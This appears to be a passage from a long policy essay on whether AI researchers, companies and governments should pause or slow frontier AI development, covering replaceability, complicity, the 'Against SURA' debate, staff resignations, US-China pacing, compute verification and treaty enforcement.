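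AI could produce either kind of case. If a company trains a model that escapes human control, the escape will involve a particular model on a particular date, and a few more weeks of safety work might have prevented it. The trigger is therefore real even if nobody knows where it is. Gradual disempowerment looks more like Parfit's torturers, since no single manager takes control away from humanity by automating a department.

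Here is Kagan's calculation for the first kind, with illustrative numbers. If 2,000 researchers together add 10 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, the average researcher adds 0.005 points. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 400,000 expected deaths, even though the added risk seems negligible.

Two corrections can shrink this figure. The first is that a researcher who quits is usually replaced, unlike the chicken that Kagan's customer doesn't buy. If the replacement does 90 percent of the work the researcher would have done, the figure falls to 40,000. The second is Budolfson's point about buffers, since a company that is short of chips may gain almost nothing from one more researcher. But a rare specialist's effect could be far above the average. So when the harm is this large, a researcher can't conclude that their effect doesn't matter just because it is tiny.

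It is just as wrong to claim an equal share of whatever a group does. Kagan gives the example of five people who save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Crediting each person with five lives would justify one of them in staying rather than leaving to save someone else, even though the other four could have saved all 25. A safety researcher on a team that is too big for its task could make the same mistake.

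### Taking part in something wrong

Whether someone is complicit in a harm is a separate question from whether they increased it. A getaway driver may have made no difference to a robbery because the gang had another driver waiting, but he still took part in it, so he can't use the other driver as a defense.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more eagerly. Judged only by the difference he would make, George should take the job. Williams thought it also mattered that George would be spending his life on a project he deeply opposes.

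MacAskill divides the moral objections to such jobs into those based on harm to victims and those based on the worker's integrity. Replaceability weakens the first kind. In his example, an engineer at a petrochemical company makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. If it emits less because of her, she makes everyone slightly better off. An objection based on integrity concerns what she does herself, so it doesn't depend in the same way on what her replacement would do.

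MacAskill defends taking some controversial jobs to give the salary away, but he excludes "reprehensible" ones, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. It isn't obvious which category fits a job building something that the builder thinks has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Unlike a hit man, the builder doesn't aim to kill anyone, but the possible harm is far greater than any oil company's.

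An argument from complicity assumes that the company is doing something wrong. If it is, its employees share responsibility because they take part, and how much they share depends on their role. Someone who designs training runs takes part more directly than someone who tests models for dangerous behavior, and both take part more directly than the company's cooks. But a researcher who thinks the company is acting at least acceptably has no reason to accept the assumption, so the real disagreement is often about whether the company is doing wrong.

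### Against SURA

In the fall of 2026, these questions became a public argument. Scott Alexander set out his objections to SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in a LessWrong post called *Against SURA*. He complained that it has no plan for what happens if the race continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which has three parts. Each is about actors who are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that making advanced AI safe is both hard and urgent:

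- Such companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to go on without them.
- Employees should quit, "regardless of whether they're in capabilities or alignment roles" and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to continue.

Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He thinks a large share of the futures in which humanity survives rely on Plan C, which covers everything else. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that many actions that help one plan hurt the other. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement. Plan C needs leading companies whose people care about safety. If those people resign and those companies stop, the race will be left to people who care less. Alexander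 concludes that we should support Plan A and prepare for Plan C, and that calls for a unilateral stop ruin Plan C without doing much for Plan A.

Putting the three duties under one name makes it easy to miss that fulfilling them would have different consequences. If the United States banned frontier AI, it would stop most of the leading companies at once. If Anthropic stopped, Plan C would lose one of the companies it depends on, and if one Anthropic engineer quit, Plan C would lose one engineer. Evidence that a US ban would be disastrous, perhaps because China would take the lead, isn't evidence that one engineer quitting would do any harm.

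Mowshowitz makes a similar point in his reply. He accepts that supporting Plan A while preparing for Plan C is right "for the world overall, in aggregate", but finds it "not obviously true" for one person or group, or on the margin. Suppose 1,000 people are worried about AI and, ideally, 500 would work on each plan. If 900 already work on Plan C, the next person should probably work on Plan A. It is a fallacy of division to infer that each person should split their efforts in the same proportions as the world should.

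He answers Alexander's claim about the damage in the same way. If everyone followed SURA, it could ruin Plan C, but he expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C on balance, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. But he agrees with Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A may well fail and much then depends on the fallback.

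Alexander could fairly respond that he was writing for thousands of readers, many of whom work in AI, and that someone who advises thousands of people should consider what happens if most of them take the advice. Considering only the marginal effect is right for one reader making one decision, but not if hundreds of readers use the same argument in the same month.

They also disagree about the public. Alexander thinks SURA would even hurt the chances of a global pause. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the future for years, doesn't discuss his argument directly, but in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) she disputes the idea that involving the public is very dangerous. She says some people imagine the public as a "wild and crazy god" that one might awaken. She also thinks too little regulation would be far worse than too much. If she is right, a resignation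 that alarms people is less risky.

### What if everyone reasons this way?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on November 28 with what he called medium confidence. He based his objection on the golden rule and drew partly on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s. In one of them, Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are in the right, such as logic, from weapons that work equally well for anybody, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C belongs with violence, because any company that believes in its own good intentions can decide to race ahead, and it will go just as fast if it is mistaken.

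Plan C also depends on the careful companies having a lead. In Buterin's description, they pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, then release their own just before the others catch up. If several companies each consider themselves the careful one and speed up to get ahead of the rest, they may all reach dangerous AI sooner, with no lead to use for safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) suggests that, as things stand, Anthropic's lead would be less than a month. So short a lead would be a serious problem for Plan C even if Anthropic were as careful as its staff believe.

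The golden rule is a good test for employees too. If researchers at five companies all stay because they think their own company is the most careful, at least four of the groups are wrong. People tend to think well of their colleagues and know little about competitors' safety teams. A researcher could reduce this bias by following a rule that would be safe for everyone to follow, such as staying only if outside evaluators also rate the company as more careful than its rivals.

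Alexander replied that he did favor bargaining. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the reply at length. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. He accepts that the second might fail. But he denies that, if bargaining fails, we should pressure the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He offers four comparisons:

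- He thinks both American parties are full of bad people who lie, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He wouldn't ask good citizens to stop voting or Democratic candidates to drop out.
- War is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or its arms suppliers to stop.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs.
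- He hates Twitter but stays on it, because otherwise bad people would dominate the public square.

These comparisons also move between levels. The nuclear one is about countries, the Twitter one is about individuals, and the Ukrainian one covers a country, its soldiers and the companies that supply it. A more serious weakness is that the better side's effort isn't itself the danger in them. A ballot can't destroy the voter's own country, and a missile in a silo does no harm until someone launches it. But an AI that escapes its makers' control could kill everyone, no matter who built it or why.

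Pace builds this feature into four comparisons. In the first, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. In the second, a country called Badistan races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and Thirdistan races to do so first. In the third, a social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying, and a rival group builds an equally deadly one that it promises to fix once everybody has joined. In the last, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than a competitor's. Pace asks whether to reward or punish the citizens and Thirdistan, whether to join the second platform, and whether to stay at the company.

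These are closer to the AI race as Pace sees it, but the first two are about what a government should do when it has already stopped the first group and can also stop the second. The natural answer is that it should stop the second, which is a good argument for regulating all AI companies, including the careful ones. It doesn't show what an employee should do when nobody has stopped the competitor. The last two are about an individual's choice, and they make joining or staying look bad. But they describe the second project as equally deadly or as a doomsday device, and Alexander would say that a more careful company is less likely to kill everyone. A researcher who thought the risk would be 20 percent with one company in front and 10 percent with another could reject Pace's comparisons and still be horrified by both risks.

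Here is how the main arguments in the dispute apply to different actors:

| Argument | One researcher | One company | One country |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone else will do it" | Mostly true of an ordinary hire, less so of a specialist | Partly true, and it may take a year or more | Depends on how close foreign rivals are |
| "Stopping throws away our lead" | Has no lead to lose, but can weaken an employer's | True if rivals continue | True if foreign rivals continue |
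| "We are more careful" | Has to compare themselves with a likely replacement | Has to compare itself with its rivals | Has to compare its companies and government with foreign ones |
| "Don't take part in a wrong" | Applies according to the person's role | Applies directly | Applies to permitting and funding as well as building |
| "What if everyone reasoned this way?" | Applies | Applies | Applies |

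The golden rule applies most easily to a single researcher, because it makes no assumption about the size of the actor. The argument about leads, which is Alexander's main reason for wanting companies to continue, applies least well, because it needs the further premise that the company's lead depends on that researcher. A researcher can therefore think that Anthropic should continue and still leave, or think that it should stop and still stay to do safety research. CA23 separates these questions by giving one set of suggestions to Anthropic as an organization and another to its employees. Irving likewise defends a conditional pause by a company without having to show that anyone should resign.

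### What employees can do together

Replaceability describes what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays. Suppose a company can find 20 suitable researchers a year. If 5 leave, it can replace them all, but if 100 leave, 80 posts stay empty. Each of the 100 could truthfully have said beforehand that the company could replace them if they alone left. Concluding from this that it could replace all 100 together is the fallacy of composition.

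OpenAI's staff gave the clearest demonstration of collective power in November 2023, when they forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman. Three days after his dismissal, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. If one engineer had made the same threat, the directors could simply have accepted the resignation.

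That revolt is weaker evidence that staff could slow AI down. The employees wanted their chief executive back, and many of them owned shares they hoped to sell in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft was also ready to hire them to do the same work. Employees who walked out to demand slower development would threaten the value of their own shares, and Microsoft would have no reason to hire them.

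Google's employees had already shown that a protest could succeed against the company's financial interest. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. The protest changed what Google did without stopping the program, so it did more for a researcher who wanted no part in the work than for one who wanted the Pentagon to give up the technology.

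The OpenAI letter also suggests a way around the problem of acting alone. Its signatories made their threat together, so nobody had to leave first. Researchers who feared a particular training run could promise to stop work on it if, say, 200 colleagues made the same promise. No one would risk their job alone, and managers would know how many people they could lose. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than enough signatures for such a threat but didn't include one. About a month after it appeared, OpenAI started training a model it called significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

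A single resignation can also have a large effect if other people respond to it. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

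Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time, as Nolan notes, two senior people still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Readers could have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but not Hubinger and Marks. Coxon and the two who stayed each contributed something the others couldn't, which is hard to fit into a rule that everyone should quit or that everyone should stay.

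Later that month, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk supported him. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged after Coxon's post and that the chief executives' calls then added to it. The order of events doesn't show that Coxon caused those calls. Amodei gave other reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, and staff had been pressuring the chief executives since July. Coxon may have brought the calls forward by a few weeks or made them easier to issue, or the chief executives might have made them anyway.

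The earlier resignations that few people noticed also matter to anyone thinking of following Coxon. If one resignation in fifty reaches an audience like his, a fiftieth of a very large effect may still be worth more than an ordinary hire's research. But the next person would have to be willing to leave knowing that hardly anyone is likely to read their post.

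## For whom is a pause infeasible?

Amodei can call a pause infeasible and say that Anthropic would stop if necessary without contradicting himself, because a company can stop its own work without being able to stop anyone else's.

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as a relation among an agent, an action, the outcome it brings about, and the context. They distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, such as economic costs, institutions and culture, which make success less likely. People can sometimes change soft constraints. Where only soft constraints apply, feasibility comes in degrees and depends on how likely the agent is to succeed if they try.

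No law of physics prevents a pause in AI development, so its feasibility is a matter of degree and varies with who is trying:

| Who tries | Pausing their own development | Pausing everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Feasible, at least for some months | Very unlikely |
| One government | Feasible if it can pass and enforce a law | Unlikely without help from other governments |
| The US and Chinese governments together | Feasible if each can check on the other | More likely, though other countries could catch up |

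Whether a pause is feasible for an agent also depends on what would happen if that agent tried to bring one about. President Trump's dislike of a slowdown therefore doesn't make one infeasible for him, but it does make one less feasible for Amodei, who would need the president's help. Each actor can truthfully blame someone else's unwillingness, even if together they could bring about a pause.

Like the AI industry, the US and Chinese governments have no procedure for making joint decisions. Calling a pause feasible "for the United States and China" therefore means that they could reach an agreement, that each could carry out its part, and that each could find out whether the other was doing the same.

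### Individual and collective restraint

Carlsmith calls capability restraint individual if one actor can do it alone. The actor may "burn a lead" by slowing down while still ahead, or drop out of the race and fall behind. Restraint is collective if several actors slow down because they agree to or because someone else, such as a government, makes them.

An actor can be a whole country as well as a company. A law that slowed every American AI company would restrain the companies collectively but the United States individually. The objection that OpenAI would carry on therefore applies to Anthropic pausing alone but not to the law, while the objection that China would carry on applies to both.

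Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more pessimistic about an international agreement. A national regulator doesn't need to build AI to decide whether a company may take its next step, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without making them. The company would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the next step is safe, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets from its competitors. Governments already ban some research, such as work on biological weapons, and usually deter most of it when they make a serious effort.

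No international body has comparable powers, and Carlsmith isn't sure that anyone should create one. If the United States had to submit its safety cases to inspectors from many countries, an inspector secretly working for China could leak American methods to Chinese projects. Countries could avoid this by stopping everything, but then they would have no agreed way to start again. Or they could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose much of its lead. So the approval step, which is routine within a country, could be the hardest part of a deal between rivals.

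### Who faces which obstacle?

Four obstacles come up most often, and they are different for each actor:

| Obstacle | One company | One government | Rival governments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Has to prove to competitors that it has slowed down | Can inspect companies under its own laws | Have to inspect sites on each other's territory |
| Algorithmic progress | Can stop only its own research | Can ban research at home | Have trouble detecting secret research abroad |
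| Falling behind | Loses ground to all its competitors | Loses ground only to foreign ones | Lose ground only to countries outside the deal |
| Domestic approval | Needs its board and probably its investors | Needs the legislature or the president | Need approval in both capitals at the same time |

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe how much is still missing for verification. The companies haven't agreed on what to limit, which could be their models' capabilities, their use of computing power, or the share of that computing power used to develop new models. They would then need someone to check compliance. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

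Large amounts of computing power are the easiest thing to check, because the chips come from a few suppliers and sit in big data centers that use a lot of electricity. A country could still expel the inspectors and resume AI development, so Carlsmith suggests that countries might build their approved data centers where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

Algorithmic progress is harder to control. It consists of better methods, which let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developer pauses, a hidden project with a fraction *f* of its computing power catches up after

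*h* × log₂(1/*f*)

where *h* is the halving time. This gives the following results:

| Hidden project's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% of the leader's | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

The real times could be longer, because a pause would leave fewer researchers and chips to test new methods. They could also be shorter if AI automated the research. The calculation is a serious objection to a pause meant to last decades, but a much weaker one to a two-year pause. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, especially if the coalition lowered the limits on computing power as methods improved.

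### Can the United States afford to slow down?

A country that slows down alone doesn't need a rival's agreement, but it must be able to withstand the consequences. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can. He uses "pacing" to mean doing frontier research below full speed while continuing to use AI everywhere else. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only its effect on national security.

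His main reason is that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That puts it several years ahead in computing power, compared with only a few months in research. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. This is roughly the result if research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own computing power. Or it could use twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese lab, stay ahead, and still have over 40 percent of its own left for safety and security.

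Parrack adds that pacing may slow labs only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Pacing would also give American labs time to improve their security.

The nine-to-one ratio compares countries, but no American company has nine times as much computing power as China. Parrack himself raises the most obvious objection, that China might pool its computing power while the United States couldn't.

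By his own figures, this would matter if the leading Chinese lab has less than about 29 percent of China's computing power. The leading American lab has 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese lab, so it would then have less than a Chinese project that pooled all of the country's computing power. If the leading Chinese lab has 20 percent, for example, the American lab has only 70 percent as much as the pooled project, even though the United States as a whole has nine times as much as China.

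Pooling all its computing power would be extremely difficult and disruptive for China. Its chips belong to many companies and include both Nvidia and Huawei designs, which don't work well together in one training run. Chinese businesses and the army would have no computing power left to run AI. If China pooled half, the American lab would be ahead whenever *c* was above about 14 percent. The United States could also pool its computing power, but that would require an agreement among rival companies or an order to combine, and it would give a few people a lot of power.

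The national ratio is much more relevant to the use of AI. Parrack points out that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. It matters less here that several companies own the chips, because a factory can use one company's model while the army uses another's. Parrack also calculates that if China spent half its computing power on research and American labs matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses. This assumes that American labs together spend as much as China, which leaves 8.5 units against 0.5 if China's total is 1. If four American labs each spent that much, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

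Other estimates of the national ratio are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of computing capacity and China 12 percent, or about 6 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1. But the ratio could change quickly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, in two scenarios:

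| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the ratio between leading labs fell proportionally, a national ratio of 3 to 1 would leave an American lab with only about 1.2 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Pacing is therefore probably feasible for the United States for a year or two, but whether it will be in 2030 depends partly on American export policy and partly on Chinese chipmakers. A complete halt to American research would be riskier than pacing, because China would need much less computing power to catch up.

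### What deal could both sides approve?

Some proposals need both governments to sign. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI systems.

A deal has to be in both countries' win-sets, Putnam's term for the agreements that would win enough support at home. Suppose the two governments negotiate over how much computing power each may use for frontier research, and express it as a ratio of American to Chinese computing power. With invented numbers, the possible deals might be:

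| Kind of deal | Lowest ratio Americans would approve | Highest ratio China would accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by the president alone | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Treaty with two-thirds of the Senate | 4 | 3 | None |
| The same treaty after pressure on China | 4 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

A deal made by the president alone is easier to reach than a treaty, but the next president could abandon it. A treaty would be more durable, but in this example it is impossible without pressure. Saying that "America and China can't agree" would not distinguish between these two kinds of agreement.

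The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein recommend such pressure in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In terms of win-sets, the threat makes having no deal worse for China, so China should accept deals it would otherwise reject.

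Such a threat is likely to have the most force in the trade in chips and computing power, much of which the US government can restrict without a vote in Congress. But the threat works only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing to slow down, and many Americans want strict controls whether or not it does. Anthropic, for instance, wants tighter controls, and expects engagement with China on safety to be most likely to succeed if America keeps its lead in computing power. If Chinese leaders think the controls will stay whatever they do, they have no reason to slow down to get them removed. They may also care less about American chips than they used to. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was building up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,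 Bessent says* (2026).

Pressure can also strengthen opponents of a slowdown in China, because an official who already favored one for safety reasons would find it harder to argue for if it looked like surrender. Singer thinks the Chinese foreign ministry's hostile reaction to the calls for pacing in September reflected the state of relations more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

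Salib and Goldstein's problem doesn't arise for the pacing that Parrack describes, because the United States could do it without asking China to accept second place. But people disagree about whether such pacing would be wise. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States can safely pace itself only if China slows down too.

### Who would keep the treaty inside China?

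If China's leaders signed a treaty and meant to keep it, they would still depend on regulators, local officials and companies, some of whom would gain by breaking it.

Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and to powerful ministries. They often enforce rules through campaigns that start strict and then fade. If the leadership shifted its attention to economic growth, a regulator might overlook one undeclared training run, and then a larger one.

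Local officials have their own reasons to help AI companies evade a pause, because their careers depend partly on growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings in both. Anhui province has the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has attracted large data centers. Officials in such places might warn a company about an inspection or decide what the inspectors see. During China's campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries in a similar way, by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Compliance improved after the central government sent its own inspectors.

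A company could also deceive every level of government. If the treaty limited the computing power used to train one model, the company might train several parts separately, some of them on smuggled chips, and combine them later. Each part would be within the limit, and an auditor who relied on the company's paperwork could miss the combined model.

From Washington, it would be hard to distinguish this from cheating by Beijing. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that China's leaders are cheating. If they are, inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding an illegal training run. If they aren't, inspectors still have a 20 percent chance of finding one that a company or local official has hidden. When inspectors do find one, the chance that Beijing is cheating is

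(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

With these illustrative numbers, Beijing is more likely to have been deceived as well. A treaty would therefore need to give a government time to investigate and shut down a violation before the other side treated it as a betrayal. A refusal to act would be much better evidence against Beijing than the violation itself.

None of this makes compliance impossible. International inspectors visit Chinese civil nuclear facilities, even though China's nuclear regulators are no more independent of the Party than its other regulators. A treaty could require competent regulators and outside inspections rather than regulatory independence, which China's system doesn't allow. The Party also has committees inside many companies, and these committees could report violations to Beijing if their members were ordered to and didn't side with the company.

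The United States would also have trouble committing to a pause. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau in charge. The Treasury Department had wanted action. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an American promise would bind the Commerce Department and Nvidia as well as the president.

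China's government might also change its mind. As long as China needs foreign chips, breaking a treaty could mean losing access to them. If it becomes self-sufficient, that penalty will matter much less.

### What did Trump and Xi agree?

The leaders' meetings in the fall of 2026 show how far the U.S. and Chinese governments were from a deal on pacing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged them to discuss the idea in September. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement.

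At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on communication in military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the accounts of that meeting differ:

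- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls these "minimum guardrails".
- Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".
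- The Chinese state news agency's account, in Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi says the countries "should" communicate more about AI's security risks and make sure that AI stays under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence", among other things.

The incident channel is the only one of these measures that both governments clearly announced. The rule about military operations would bind both countries' armed forces, but the report of it comes from an American official. None of the reported agreements limits how fast a company may develop AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

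Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw these curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as tests of the two countries' détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

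### Could a pause do more harm than good?

A pause could be feasible and still be a mistake. Critics can argue that governments that keep their promises would stop while others cheated. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the Chinese government is unlikely to make robust commitments on AI safety or keep them. The general fear of cheating has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, and foreign governments learned the scale of the program only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. A secret AI research team could be far smaller, which might make it even harder to detect.

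Catching such a team might require governments to watch researchers everywhere. Carlsmith, who supports putting serious effort into restraint, finds the surveillance this would take "extremely scary". Within a country, one body can approve AI while others build it, but no neutral body could easily do that between rival powers. The authority to stop AI development might therefore end up with whoever controlled the most powerful AI. A dominant country, or a single international project, could use the danger of AI to justify ruling everyone else.

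If democracies slowed down more than dictatorships did, they could lose their lead for good and face the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears. Even if a pause slowed both equally, chips and research ideas would accumulate while it lasted, so AI could suddenly improve when it ended, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between. A badly run pause could also provoke a political backlash that made later safety rules impossible.

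A pause would also delay safe superintelligence, which might prevent many of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that even a perfectly run pause should usually last a few years at most.

A simplified version of that calculation shows what a pause has to achieve. Suppose that superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *p* if developers built it now, and would otherwise end all other causes of death. Waiting a year lowers *p* by *d*, but each person has a chance *m* of dying in the meantime. Waiting improves a person's chance of survival if

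*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.75 percent, the average death rate, and *p* is 20 percent, a year's delay has to lower the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. If *p* is 80 percent, it has to lower the risk by only 0.15 points, because people who rush are less likely to survive to enjoy the benefits.

The same formula can apply to humanity as a whole if *m* is the yearly chance of some other disaster that ends civilization. Carlsmith puts that chance at 0.1 percent, which makes the required improvement even smaller. He thinks a pause could easily bring enough improvement to justify a few years of delay, though perhaps not decades. A pause of any length would fall short if nobody made progress on safety during it.

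Much of this case is convincing against particular kinds of pause. The danger of a world-dominating authority comes from enforcing an agreement between countries, and it doesn't arise if one company stops or a national regulator refuses to approve a model. The danger of losing ground to dictatorships is greatest if democracies stop alone, and smaller if China stops too. A critic who raises both dangers has to say which pause each one applies to. Both can also fairly be compared with the dangers of a race, which could put just as much power in the hands of one government or company. Carlsmith adds that some critics admit humanity might need to slow down to survive, and that in those cases their position amounts to "our plan is to die."

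### How governments could lose the option

Governments that reject a pause now may want one later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI's technical governance team, examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI. It identifies three likely routes, which would affect different actors:

- **Chips spread.** If companies in many countries own enough advanced chips, an agreement between the United States and China will no longer cover everyone who matters.
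- **Methods improve.** If the computing power needed halves every 8 months, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take 12,500 in two years. Governments would have to find and monitor many more sites.
- **Someone releases a dangerous model.** Once people have copied it, no government can recall it. A single company's decision could therefore take the option away from every government.

The third route is a clear case of an argument legitimately moving from one company to the whole international system. The linking premise is that people can copy a model cheaply and run it anywhere, so one release affects everybody.

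Barnett argues that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return has arrived, so he recommends that governments act early. He believes they could preserve the option of restraining AI at relatively low cost. For example, they might track where large numbers of advanced chips are. Tracking chips wouldn't commit them to a pause, but it would give officials some of the power that critics of a pause fear, so officials would also need limits on how they use the information.
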